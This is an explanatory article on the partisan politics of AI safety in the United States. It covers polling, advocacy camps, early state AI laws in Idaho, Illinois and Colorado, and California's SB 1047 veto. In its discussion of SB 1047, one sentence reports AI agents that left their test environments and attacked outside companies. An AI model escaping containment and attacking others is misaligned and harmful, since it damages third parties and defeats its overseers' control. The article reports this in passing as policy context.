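# Political polarisation over AI safety and its effect on policy

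## What it means for AI safety to become a party issue

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, especially frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Until about 2023, it was a concern of researchers, the companies building the models and small groups of legislators from both US parties. By the November 2026 congressional elections, candidates were campaigning on AI, and the two parties in Washington had taken largely opposing positions on how to regulate it.

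People use the phrase "AI safety" for several different concerns, so two politicians can both promise safe AI and want opposite laws. *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, published by Axios in June 2024, traced the phrase's history. Researchers first used it about a decade earlier for the fear that an advanced system might pursue goals of its own and destroy civilisation. Specialists in discrimination then warned about biased software in policing, lending and hiring. After the release of ChatGPT in 2022, companies added filters against false or hateful output. Critics on the right called these filters "woke", and Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, led an effort to make "safety" mean removing them.

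### Salience and polarisation

Saying that AI "has become political" may mean that the public now cares about it, that politicians have split over it, or that voters have split over it. These can happen separately.

Salience is the attention and weight the public gives an issue. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that, before the 2026 elections, 44 per cent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, against 84 per cent for the economy. AI ranked eleventh of the 16 issues in the survey. Measures of salience depend a good deal on whether voters are asked to rate an issue or to choose the most important one. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, cites an October poll in which fewer than 1 per cent of voters chose AI and data centres (the large computing sites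 that run AI models) as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Yet 55 per cent of Ohio voters called the same subject a crucial or major factor.

Polarisation is a growing distance between the parties' positions, whether among politicians, voters or both. The clearest evidence on politicians comes from NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, for which the journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members of Congress by their public statements and bills. She classed nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans as generally positive towards AI and nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats as generally critical. Mathur calls her method subjective, and she moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed" after their offices objected.

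Among the public, Democrats have overtaken Republicans in concern about AI since 2023, but the gap between the parties has narrowed. Pew has asked adults since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life leaves them more concerned than excited. According to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), 59 per cent of Republicans and 46 per cent of Democrats were more concerned in 2023. By 2025 the parties were a point apart, and in June 2026 the figures were 49 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats. The increase from one point to seven in a year counts as polarisation, but the gap is still smaller than the 13 points recorded in 2023, when Congress was still working on AI across party lines.

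### Partisan cues and issue ownership

Few voters have time to study how companies test a model or who should be liable when it fails, so many look for a partisan cue, a signal from a party or its leader about which side to take. President Trump's enthusiasm for the industry is the strongest cue on the Republican side. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach had "really set things back in Congress", while Representative Vince Fong, a Republican, called the president's leadership critical. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a prominent supporter of state AI rules, gives Republican voters a competing cue.

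The Pew figures are consistent with voters taking cues from party leaders, because opinion changed most among those closest to each party's ideology. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while it hardly changed among moderates in both parties. But a survey like this cannot establish the cause. Liberal Democrats may have been reacting to the industry's alliance with Trump or to new data centres, without any prompting from their leaders.

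Issue ownership is voters' belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. A party that owns an issue helps its candidates by drawing attention to it. Neither party clearly owned AI in autumn 2026. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which few adults thought either party had an advantage. But Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, cite a September YouGov poll in which likely voters trusted Democrats more. The results may differ partly because the first poll covered adults and the second likely voters.

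Democrats were trying to take ownership of the issue. Mills and Curi cite a count made for the pro-regulation group Reset Tech, which covered what 21 possible presidential contenders published between January and mid-October 2026. Their mentions of technology on X nearly quadrupled. The count includes all technology topics, such as phone bans in schools, so it overstates the attention to AI and is weak evidence of attention to frontier AI.

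### The camps

The people who argue over AI policy fall roughly into four camps, and each has members or allies in both parties.

One camp worries that a very capable AI system could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Another camp gives priority to present harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs, and many of its members criticised the letter for drawing attention away from those harms. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay by Luke Thorburn and colleagues, describes the dispute and argues that few people fit either stereotype. Thorburn and colleagues think the main substantive disagreement is over how likely an uncontrollable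 system is. Both sides of that disagreement include people on the political left and right. Worry about jobs is also common in both parties. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 75 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans said AI would mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

Industry groups seeking light rules form a third camp. Their best-known political organisation, Leading the Future, supports candidates of both parties. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But the industry is divided. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, gave about $40 million to organisations linked to Public First, a network that favours regulation, according to *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet that draws on a Politico investigation. Thorburn and his colleagues write that talk of extinction can also serve AI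 companies, because it makes their products sound powerful, attracts investors and recruits, and can help the companies shape the rules.

Populists hostile to large technology firms make up the last camp. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders backed a plan to give the public a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies. *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* (Cervantes, 2026) quotes him attacking "Big Tech oligarchs". On the right, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has criticised AI forcefully, while most of his party favours light regulation. Both men distrust the same companies, so they could vote together even where they would choose different remedies.

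These camps also cause disputes within each party, most of which a comparison of Democrats with Republicans would miss. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) describes Republicans as divided over children's online safety, copyright and data centres, and Democrats as divided over a moratorium proposed by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

### The institutions

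Much American AI legislation begins in the states. The Cato Institute counts more than 1,000 AI-related bills in state legislatures over their last two sessions. A developer that sells one model nationwide may find it simplest to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, and Cato objects to state regulation of model development largely for this reason.

Congress can override state AI laws by passing a federal law on the same subject, which is called pre-emption. Some pre-emption bills replace state rules with a national standard, as Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed for frontier AI in June 2026. The state-law moratorium proposed in 2025 would have blocked most state and local AI regulation for ten years without setting a national standard. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 52 per cent of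 adults surveyed early that year wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulation, 15 per cent chose the states and a third were unsure. People who prefer federal leadership may still oppose blocking state laws before any federal ones exist.

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Certain budget bills need only a simple majority, and supporters of the moratorium on state AI laws attached it to one of these in 2025. The president can veto a bill that passes both chambers, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

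A strict party-line division in Congress stops almost any federal AI law, even one that most voters in both parties support. Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 of the 435 House seats in the 2026 midterms, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). With 54 senators, they would need six Republicans to end debate on an ordinary bill. Overriding a veto would take 13 Republican senators and about 35 Republican representatives, if everyone voted.

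Party primaries are one of the two main points at which money enters the politics of AI safety. In a primary, voters choose the party's candidate for the general election, and in districts where one party dominates, that choice usually decides who wins the seat. Turnout is generally lower than in the general election, so a small, motivated group has more influence. The two biggest AI spending networks put $50.7 million into the 2026 primaries, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

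Most of that money moves through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future has a main super PAC, one affiliate for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans, and a non-profit arm that can run advertisements without disclosing its donors. Super PACs need not mention the issue that concerns them, and Curi (2026) observed in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that television and digital advertisements from Leading the Future and Public First largely avoided AI. Such spending can frighten or reassure a legislator without making AI more salient to anyone else.

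### Judging the results

Cases can be compared by whether a law passed, how far legislators weakened or strengthened it on the way, whether it addresses the harm people argued about, and whether it lasted.

Whether a bill passed is the easiest measure to establish and the least informative. Sponsors often give up duties or penalties in exchange for votes, so readers need to compare the final text with the original bill. Laws also vary widely in how well they fit the harm at issue. The Take It Down Act, which passed the House by 409 votes to 2, bans publishing intimate images, including AI-made ones, without the subject's consent, which is the harm its supporters described. New York's data-centre moratorium, the only one any state had passed by late October 2026, restricts construction and does not directly affect how frontier models behave. Durability is also uncertain, since a later legislature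 may repeal a law or postpone its start, a court may strike it down, and Congress may pre-empt it. Defeated bills count as outcomes too. State AI laws stayed in force, for example, when the proposed moratorium on them failed. None of these measures shows whether a law prevented harm, and many AI laws are too recent for anyone to know.

Argument quality means that the claims made publicly for a policy are accurate, concern the harm at stake, and support that specific policy. A resident may be right that a new data centre has raised local electricity bills, but that is a good reason to change who pays for power lines, not to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won Michigan's Senate race, tied AI to jobs and affordability while calling for a new federal agency and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Fear for jobs could justify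 an agency, but a ban on superintelligence needs a further argument about what such systems would do.

An argument's soundness doesn't determine whether it helps pass a good law, and the camps judge laws by different aims. If a federal law set safety duties for frontier developers and overrode state rules, an industry group might welcome having one set of rules instead of many, while a safety advocate would ask whether the federal duties were stronger than the state duties they replaced. Civil-liberties groups may object for other reasons. The Cato Institute warns that bipartisan pressure to "do something" about chatbots and children could produce laws that damage privacy and free expression, even if those laws did protect some children.

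### Timeline, 2023–2026

- **2023–2024:** Members of both parties work together on AI, and a House task force with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats publishes joint recommendations at the end of 2024.
- **May 2025:** House Republicans advance the ten-year state-law moratorium as part of a budget bill.
- **July 2025:** The Senate rejects the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.
- **August 2025:** Leading the Future launches. Public First later forms in opposition to it.
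- **December 2025:** Republicans drop another attempt at a moratorium from the annual defence bill, as Beecher Local reported in *Debate over AI heats up as GOP scraps moratorium* (2025).
- **June 2026:** Trahan and Obernolte release their framework, and Trahan says she hopes for action within the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). Trump signs an executive order calling on developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review, an event that Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) cover in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
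- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win both chambers of Congress, and Trump vows to veto their legislation, as reported in the Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate*.

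## Early state AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado, 2019-2022

State legislatures passed some of the first American laws regulating AI between 2019 and 2022, before most politicians had a party line on it. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines why some of these laws won votes from both parties while others did not. The researchers surveyed state legislators, then followed four cases through hearings, floor debates and votes. Legislatures enacted 19 measures specifically about AI in those years. Most set up study groups, built state expertise or encouraged the industry, and the four cases come from the few that imposed rules.

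These laws covered software that scores criminal defendants, screens job applicants, prices insurance or recognises faces. None concerned frontier AI. They are relevant to polarisation because legislators had to take positions on an unfamiliar technology with few partisan cues to guide them.

### Four triggers of party conflict

Jacobson and colleagues argue that four "triggers" can make a new issue partisan. One is the definition of the problem. Legislators can object to the same program because nobody outside the company can inspect it, or because it treats racial groups differently. Secrecy was a fairly new complaint with little partisan history, but Democrats and Republicans had argued about racial discrimination for decades. The choice of policy tool also matters, because a duty to tell people about AI costs little, whereas mandatory tests, bans and new agencies reopen old disagreements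 about the size of government.

Legislators also take cues from the people who testify. A hearing with civil-rights groups on one side and business associations on the other looks like many earlier party fights. Academics can reassure members of both parties, and an established industry that fears losing business to AI can persuade Republicans to support regulation. The last trigger is the policy area to which sponsors attach the bill. Each area has its regular committees, lobbyists and arguments, and political scientists call the whole a policy subsystem. If a bill covers police software, for example, the parties may bring their existing quarrels over policing to it.

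AI is used in many fields, so sponsors have some choice of subsystem. Jacobson and colleagues call the search for the most favourable one "subsystem shopping". It resembles venue shopping, in which campaigners look for the court, agency or committee most likely to agree with them, but sponsors choose the subject rather than the institution. A sponsor could present limits on facial recognition as a policing, schools or privacy bill. The triggers overlap, since a sponsor who defines the problem as racial bias will probably also attract civil-rights witnesses. Four cases are too few to show which trigger matters most.

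### What state legislators wanted

In December 2021 the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators. 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2 per cent. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample, compared with 54 per cent of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part.

Of those who answered, 65 per cent said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no statistically significant difference between the parties. Ninety-six per cent agreed that AI needed careful management. The parties differed on how firmly to regulate AI and on particular uses of it.

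| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support data-privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation of AI | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
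| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |

Another 53 per cent of Republican respondents wanted governments to monitor AI and offer incentives without formal rules, and 8 per cent preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Asked whom policymakers should listen to, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. But on ethical and social questions, both parties' respondents ranked academics second of seven groups on average.

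The parties may agree less about starting now than the survey suggests. The sample contained only about 43 Democrats, so the survey could easily have missed a real 15-point gap between the parties. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is harder to explain by chance. Legislators who answered a survey about AI may also differ from the 98 per cent who did not.

### Idaho: from a bias test to open records

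Idaho's law covered pretrial risk assessment tools, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a crime while on bail. Judges can consider the scores but do not have to follow them. Representative Greg Chaney, a Republican, and Senator Cherie Buckner-Webb, a Democrat, introduced the bill together, according to KTVB's *Bipartisan bill seeks to prevent racial bias in criminal risk-assessment*.

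The original version of the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) would have barred state and local governments from using a tool until formal tests had shown it to be "free of bias". It required the tool to predict equally well for people in legally protected groups and for everyone else, with errors balanced between them, and required officials to publish a report of the tests.

In committee, Representative Hartgen disputed that such bias existed. Mark Manweiler, speaking for the state's criminal defence lawyers, argued instead that the bail system already treated people without money unfairly, and that bias in algorithms was a theoretical problem by comparison. Reformers hoped to replace cash bail with risk scores, so a test the tools could not pass would have blocked their plan. Chaney later wrote, in *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* (2019), that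 resistance was strongest once it emerged that nobody could show the tools to be free of bias. He also told MuckRock, for *Idaho transparency bill would increase public access to pretrial risk tools*, that the committee got "bogged down" in how to test for bias.

After the bill narrowly cleared the committee, Chaney himself moved the Idaho Legislature's *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118* (2019), which replaced the test with a transparency requirement. Plural Policy's *H 118* (2019) records that the House passed the new version 66 to 2 and the Senate passed it 33 to 0. After the Senate's changes, the House passed the final version 60 to 0.

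People supported transparency for different reasons. The ACLU of Idaho's *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019) supported the bill, with amendments, because of racial bias in the tools. Haunschild's *House Bill 118* (2019), written for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative group, rated the bill favourably because it promoted open government. The bill also had commercial support from Jeff Clayton, who led a trade association of bail insurers and was central to drafting and amending it. His members earned money when defendants needed bail, so risk scores that led to more releases without bail threatened their business. Clayton urged legislators to require transparency even if they could not agree about bias, and to let academics look for the bias afterwards.

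Supporters also practised subsystem shopping, which means moving an issue into a different policy area. An ACLU representative told the committee about a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. According to Jacobson and colleagues, the example turned a dispute about criminal justice into one about how government uses software, which interested legislators who had opposed the bill.

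The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019) lets anyone inspect the records and data behind a tool that courts use to score criminal defendants. The amendments strengthened the original bill by giving parties to a criminal case the right to see how a tool had calculated the defendant's score, and by barring companies from using trade secrecy to withhold a tool's records in civil cases, where the original had barred this only in criminal ones. But the amendments also removed the duty to test tools for bias, so a court may use a biased tool as long as its records are open.

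The bargain did little to keep biased tools out of courtrooms, which was the purpose of the original bill, but it gave defendants and researchers a way to challenge them. Chaney's own preference is unclear. In his essay, he did not want the test to eliminate the tools, because researchers might still improve them, but in MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, he said he would rather eliminate the tools than use biased ones.

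### Illinois: from consent to race data

Representative Jaime Andrade, a Chicago Democrat, learned in a university data course that employers were using AI to analyse the faces and voices of job applicants in recorded interviews. His 2019 bill required employers to tell applicants about the analysis, explain how it worked and obtain their consent, but it did not require the software to be fair.

That modest approach appealed to Republicans. Representative Davidsmeyer called it a good "personal protection bill" after confirming that employers mainly had to inform people. The sharpest criticism came from another Chicago Democrat, Mary Flowers. TechTarget's *A backlash emerges over automated interviewing* reports her argument that the bill would protect employers who used discriminatory software, because they could point to the applicant's consent. Applicants who need a job also can't easily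 refuse.

The House passed the bill by 101 votes to 3, and the Senate then weakened it. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 2557* (2019), a Senate amendment removed the requirements for written notice and written consent. Employers would now have to delete videos only if an applicant asked, rather than automatically. The state Chamber of Commerce had requested this change, partly so companies could use the videos to improve their software. The amended bill passed the Senate by 58 votes to 0 and the House by 115 to 0.

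Andrade had little need for these concessions to win votes, because the bill had already passed the House easily and a Senate committee unanimously before anyone filed the amendment. The changes made the law more acceptable to business but somewhat worse for applicants.

Two years later Andrade returned to the question that Flowers had raised. The Illinois General Assembly's *An Act concerning employment* required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of the applicants they hired, and of those the software had selected or rejected for an in-person interview. A state department would then check the figures for racial bias. The requirement applied only to employers that relied "solely" on AI analysis of a video to choose whom to interview, so a company could probably avoid it by involving a recruiter in the decision. The requirement also had no enforcement provisions.

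Even so, some legislators thought the reporting too heavy a burden on small businesses. LegiScan's *IL HB0053* (2021) records votes of 112 to 5 in the House and 43 to 11 in the Senate. Jacobson and colleagues see an emerging party divide, because the opponents in both chambers were a small group of Republicans. But opposition in the House had grown by only two votes since the first vote in 2019. The change was clearer in the Senate, which had previously been unanimous. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, spoke for the bill as a way of "dipping our toe in the water".

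### Colorado: a party-line law and a bipartisan one

Colorado passed its two laws a year apart, with very different results. The 2021 law dealt with insurers that use algorithms and outside data, such as credit histories, to set prices or make other decisions about customers. Its supporters worried that such data could disadvantage racial minorities even when an insurer never asked about race. For example, Kuwik (2021) told a Senate committee in *Restrict Insurers' Use of External Consumer Data* that Black adults were more likely to be refused loans at every income level, which pushed them towards expensive credit and lower credit scores.

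All four triggers were present in Colorado's SB169. The sponsors defined the problem as discrimination and proposed regulating private companies, in an area where the parties already disagreed about consumer protection. Twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice organisations testified in favour. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for major changes. No academics testified. LegiScan's *CO SB169* (2021) lists 25 sponsors, all Democrats, and final votes of 41 to 23 in the House and 19 to 13 in the Senate. Jacobson and colleagues describe the vote as a straight party-line split.

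The bill became milder as it went through the legislature. The version summarised in *Senate Bill 21-169* (Colorado General Assembly, 2021) barred insurers from considering race or other protected characteristics in any insurance practice. The enacted version prohibits unfair discrimination on those grounds (Colorado General Assembly, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data*, 2021). The state insurance commissioner has to write the rules that implement its ban on discriminatory data and algorithms. The commissioner first had to consult those affected, and no rule could take effect before January 2023 (BillTrack50, 2021). *Colorado Law Bars Insurance Discrimination By Data* (Morelli, 2021) explains that the law does not directly ban the use of credit histories, but insurers have to demonstrate that their use of data does not discriminate.

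Jacobson and colleagues describe Colorado's law as self-testing and self-reporting without enforcement. That description seems to understate the law, which prohibits discrimination and puts the burden of proof on insurers. Democrats gave up some speed and certainty and won no Republican votes, but they kept a firmer rule against bias than Idaho or Illinois had adopted.

In 2022 the legislature passed a facial recognition law that temporarily stopped police forces and public schools from acquiring more of the technology, set interim rules for its use and created a group to develop permanent policy. These measures were stricter than the notices required in Illinois, and racial bias was again among the concerns. Yet some Republicans voted for the law, including vocal opponents of the insurance law.

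Jacobson and colleagues give much of the credit to the witnesses. Six academics testified or sent statements, all in support of the restrictions. The only two opposing witnesses represented the Security Industry Association and Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company with little lobbying experience. Likely users of the technology were divided. A representative of Colorado's police chiefs favoured a pause, while the head of an information-sharing consortium said that facial recognition could improve public safety under reasonable rules. By covering schools as well as the police, the sponsors also moved the debate away from the usual party argument about crime.

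The comparison cannot show that the professors changed any votes. The insurance law restricted private businesses, while the facial-recognition law restricted the government. Conservatives may distrust state surveillance without academic advice. Sponsors may also find it easier to recruit expert witnesses for a bill that already has broad appeal.

### The price of agreement

Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement on weak rules may be a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may accept a duty to inform people because it costs business little, implies that the technology is acceptable and may prevent stricter rules. Democrats may accept it because nothing stronger can pass, or because they hope to strengthen it later. Both sides vote for the weak rule, but their disagreement returns when someone proposes a stronger one.

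Illinois is the only one of the three states where the study examines legislators revisiting the same law, and that case supports the warning only in part. Some Republicans objected to the stronger version, but most of the House still voted for it. Idaho fits the theory less well, since a Republican originally proposed the strict rule. The study also has to infer private motives from public debates and an anonymous survey of other legislators. Its account of pseudo-consensus is plausible, but these cases do not establish how common it was.

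Studying only enacted laws probably makes early AI policy look more bipartisan than it was. Colorado's insurance bill passed because Democrats controlled the legislature. In a state with divided control, the same party-line split would have killed the bill, and a study of enacted laws would have missed it. Research that includes failed bills offers a partial check. In *Making AI policy*, Grossmann (2025) interviewed the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi about 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, some of which never became law. Parinandi and his co-authors found that Democrats were more interested in consumer protection bills, while bills for economic development and other purposes showed no clear party pattern.

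Some conditions that helped these laws pass were also temporary. In Colorado, the companies that made facial-recognition software had few allies and little experience of state politics. Jacobson and colleagues note that AI developers' lobbying has since become more coordinated. Developers also had a more direct interest in later state bills that regulated frontier models themselves.

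## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have imposed safety duties on developers of frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill also written by Wiener. Both men are Democrats, and their party controlled both chambers of the legislature. Most of the public argument took place among Democrats and within the AI industry.

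### What SB 1047 required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered very few models. It applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million worth of computing power. It also applied to companies that fine-tuned (further trained) a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

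SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human supervision in ways that would be criminal for a person. The definition covered other harms of similar severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

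Under SB 1047, before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety plan, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The plan had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess the model, keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours.

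The Attorney General could sue developers that broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model just above the cost threshold, a first penalty could reach about $10 million. Before any harm occurred, the Attorney General could ask a court to order a developer to comply.

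The bill also protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported serious risks, even when the developer had broken no law. It required companies that rented out large computing clusters to check the identity of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model.

### Amendments, votes and veto

Legislators amended SB 1047 at least nine times between March and August 2024, judging by the dates in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) and on the California Legislature's April version. The first version relied on a "positive safety determination". *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes this as a developer's reasonable belief that a model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one.

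Most later changes narrowed the bill. In June Wiener added the $100 million threshold and limited the shutdown duty to models the developer still controlled. In August he accepted several changes that Anthropic had requested. These removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications and a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division. They also limited the largest fines to cases of harm or imminent threat, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm with a duty to take "reasonable care", a more familiar legal standard.

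The Assembly passed the final version by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, among the 48 members in favour. Democrats held 62 of the Assembly's 80 seats, so at least 16 of them opposed the bill or did not vote. California legislators often abstain rather than vote against a colleague's bill.

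The Senate vote nearly matched the chamber's party balance of 31 Democrats and nine Republicans, and all the bill's formal sponsors were Democrats. So the parties differed on the floor, probably more than one would expect from the public argument, but Republicans had too few seats to stop the bill. The decisive opposition came from other Democrats, above all Newsom.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. His main objection was that it selected models by size and cost without considering how people used them. The rules would cover a large model that answered routine customer questions but might miss a smaller one used for something dangerous. *California's AI Contradiction*, from the free-market R Street Institute, quotes his complaint that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". This was a fair description of which models the bill covered, but its safety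 duties concerned critical harm, so a developer would not have had to prove that every routine answer was safe.

### Supporters and opponents

Eight Democratic members of California's delegation in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, also opposed it. Many of these politicians represented areas with a high concentration of AI companies and their employees, which may have influenced them, but several also argued that Congress should set the rules.

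OpenAI, Google, Meta and the start-up investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed SB 1047. Anthropic first asked for changes, then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, by then campaigning for Donald Trump, said California should probably pass the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign it, including some whose employers wanted him to veto it.

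Researchers also disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped create modern AI, supported it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. Voters in 2024 had no clear partisan cue, because Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill while Pelosi and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it.

### Checking the claims

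Y Combinator warned in June 2024 that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. The 16 April version of SB 1047 did require developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which carries a prison term in California. But perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so a developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed it. The August amendments removed the perjury provision. The final bill relied on civil lawsuits, though it left other laws, including criminal ones, in force.

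The warning that start-ups would come under the bill was more reasonable in April than in August. The April text also covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, regardless of what they cost to train. As training became cheaper, a small company might eventually have built such a model. By August, a $100 million minimum training cost had largely removed that risk. State officials could change the computing threshold from 2027, but they could not lower the cost minimum.

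Li made a less direct argument about small companies, which often build on models that larger developers release for anyone to download and modify. She warned that a shutdown requirement would make people afraid to build on them. The final text did not support that fear, because "full shutdown" covered only copies under the developer's control. But developers still had to take reasonable care over the risks of modified copies. That duty might have led Meta to withhold a powerful model, so Li's worry about open models was sounder than her reading of the shutdown clause.

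Supporters exaggerated too. Wiener said the bill merely required the largest developers to carry out the safety testing they had already promised. This was accurate about testing, but the bill's final text also imposed yearly outside audits, a shutdown capability, large penalties and a deadline for reporting incidents. Companies had not volunteered for all of that, which helps explain why they resisted the bill.

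The claim that catastrophe was near is harder to judge. The employees warned in their letter that the most powerful models might soon help people acquire biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. The bill's findings more cautiously described what future AI "may" have the potential to do. The duties it placed on developers didn't depend on catastrophe being near, since a developer could test a model and release it if it posed no unreasonable risk.

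Later events support part of the warning. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that left their test environments and attacked outside companies. It reports no harm on the scale that SB 1047 defined as critical.

Some inaccurate criticisms still led to amendments that improved the bill, judged by Wiener's stated aim of regulating only the largest developers. Critics overstated the danger of jail, but the perjury clause was a needless threat in a bill that already allowed large civil penalties. Critics who raised concerns about start-ups had identified a real weakness in the early definition. They kept making their claims after the bill was amended, and some attacked provisions that had already been removed.

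### The rival polls

Both sides published polls that appeared to show public support for their position. In a July 2024 poll, the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told Californians that SB 1047 would require companies developing advanced AI to conduct safety tests, and would make them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. Of those polled, 59 per cent supported the bill and 20 per cent opposed it. A David Binder Research poll for the Center for AI Safety, a group behind the bill, found 77 per cent support for a proposal to make companies test AI models for safety risks.

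The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described it in a poll question as creating a state agency to determine how companies could develop AI models. The Chamber also told respondents that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out orders from "state bureaucrats", and that some people feared companies would leave California and take jobs with them. Given this description, 28 per cent supported the bill and 46 per cent opposed it.

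Support differed by 31 percentage points between two polls that both named the bill. Different samples may explain some of the gap, but the wording probably explains most of it. Few respondents would have known much about SB 1047 beforehand, so many were reacting to the description in the question. The Chamber's description was also less accurate. The bill allowed fines of that size only for models that cost over $100 million to train, and the nine-member board in the final version would have approved thresholds and other regulations but not directed how companies built models. The supporters' questions were closer to the bill's text but left out its costs.

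For a fairer poll in August, the AI Policy Institute worked with Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, and gave respondents arguments from both sides. More than 60 per cent supported the bill and about a quarter opposed it. This suggests that Californians liked the idea even after hearing objections. It does not show that they cared enough to punish a governor who vetoed it, and Newsom had little reason to think they did.

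### The working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, the office of the Governor of California (2024) announced that Newsom had asked leading experts to help develop "workable guardrails" and would work with the legislature on the subject in its next session. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a Berkeley computer scientist, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge. Their final report in June 2025 favoured public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more outside evaluation.

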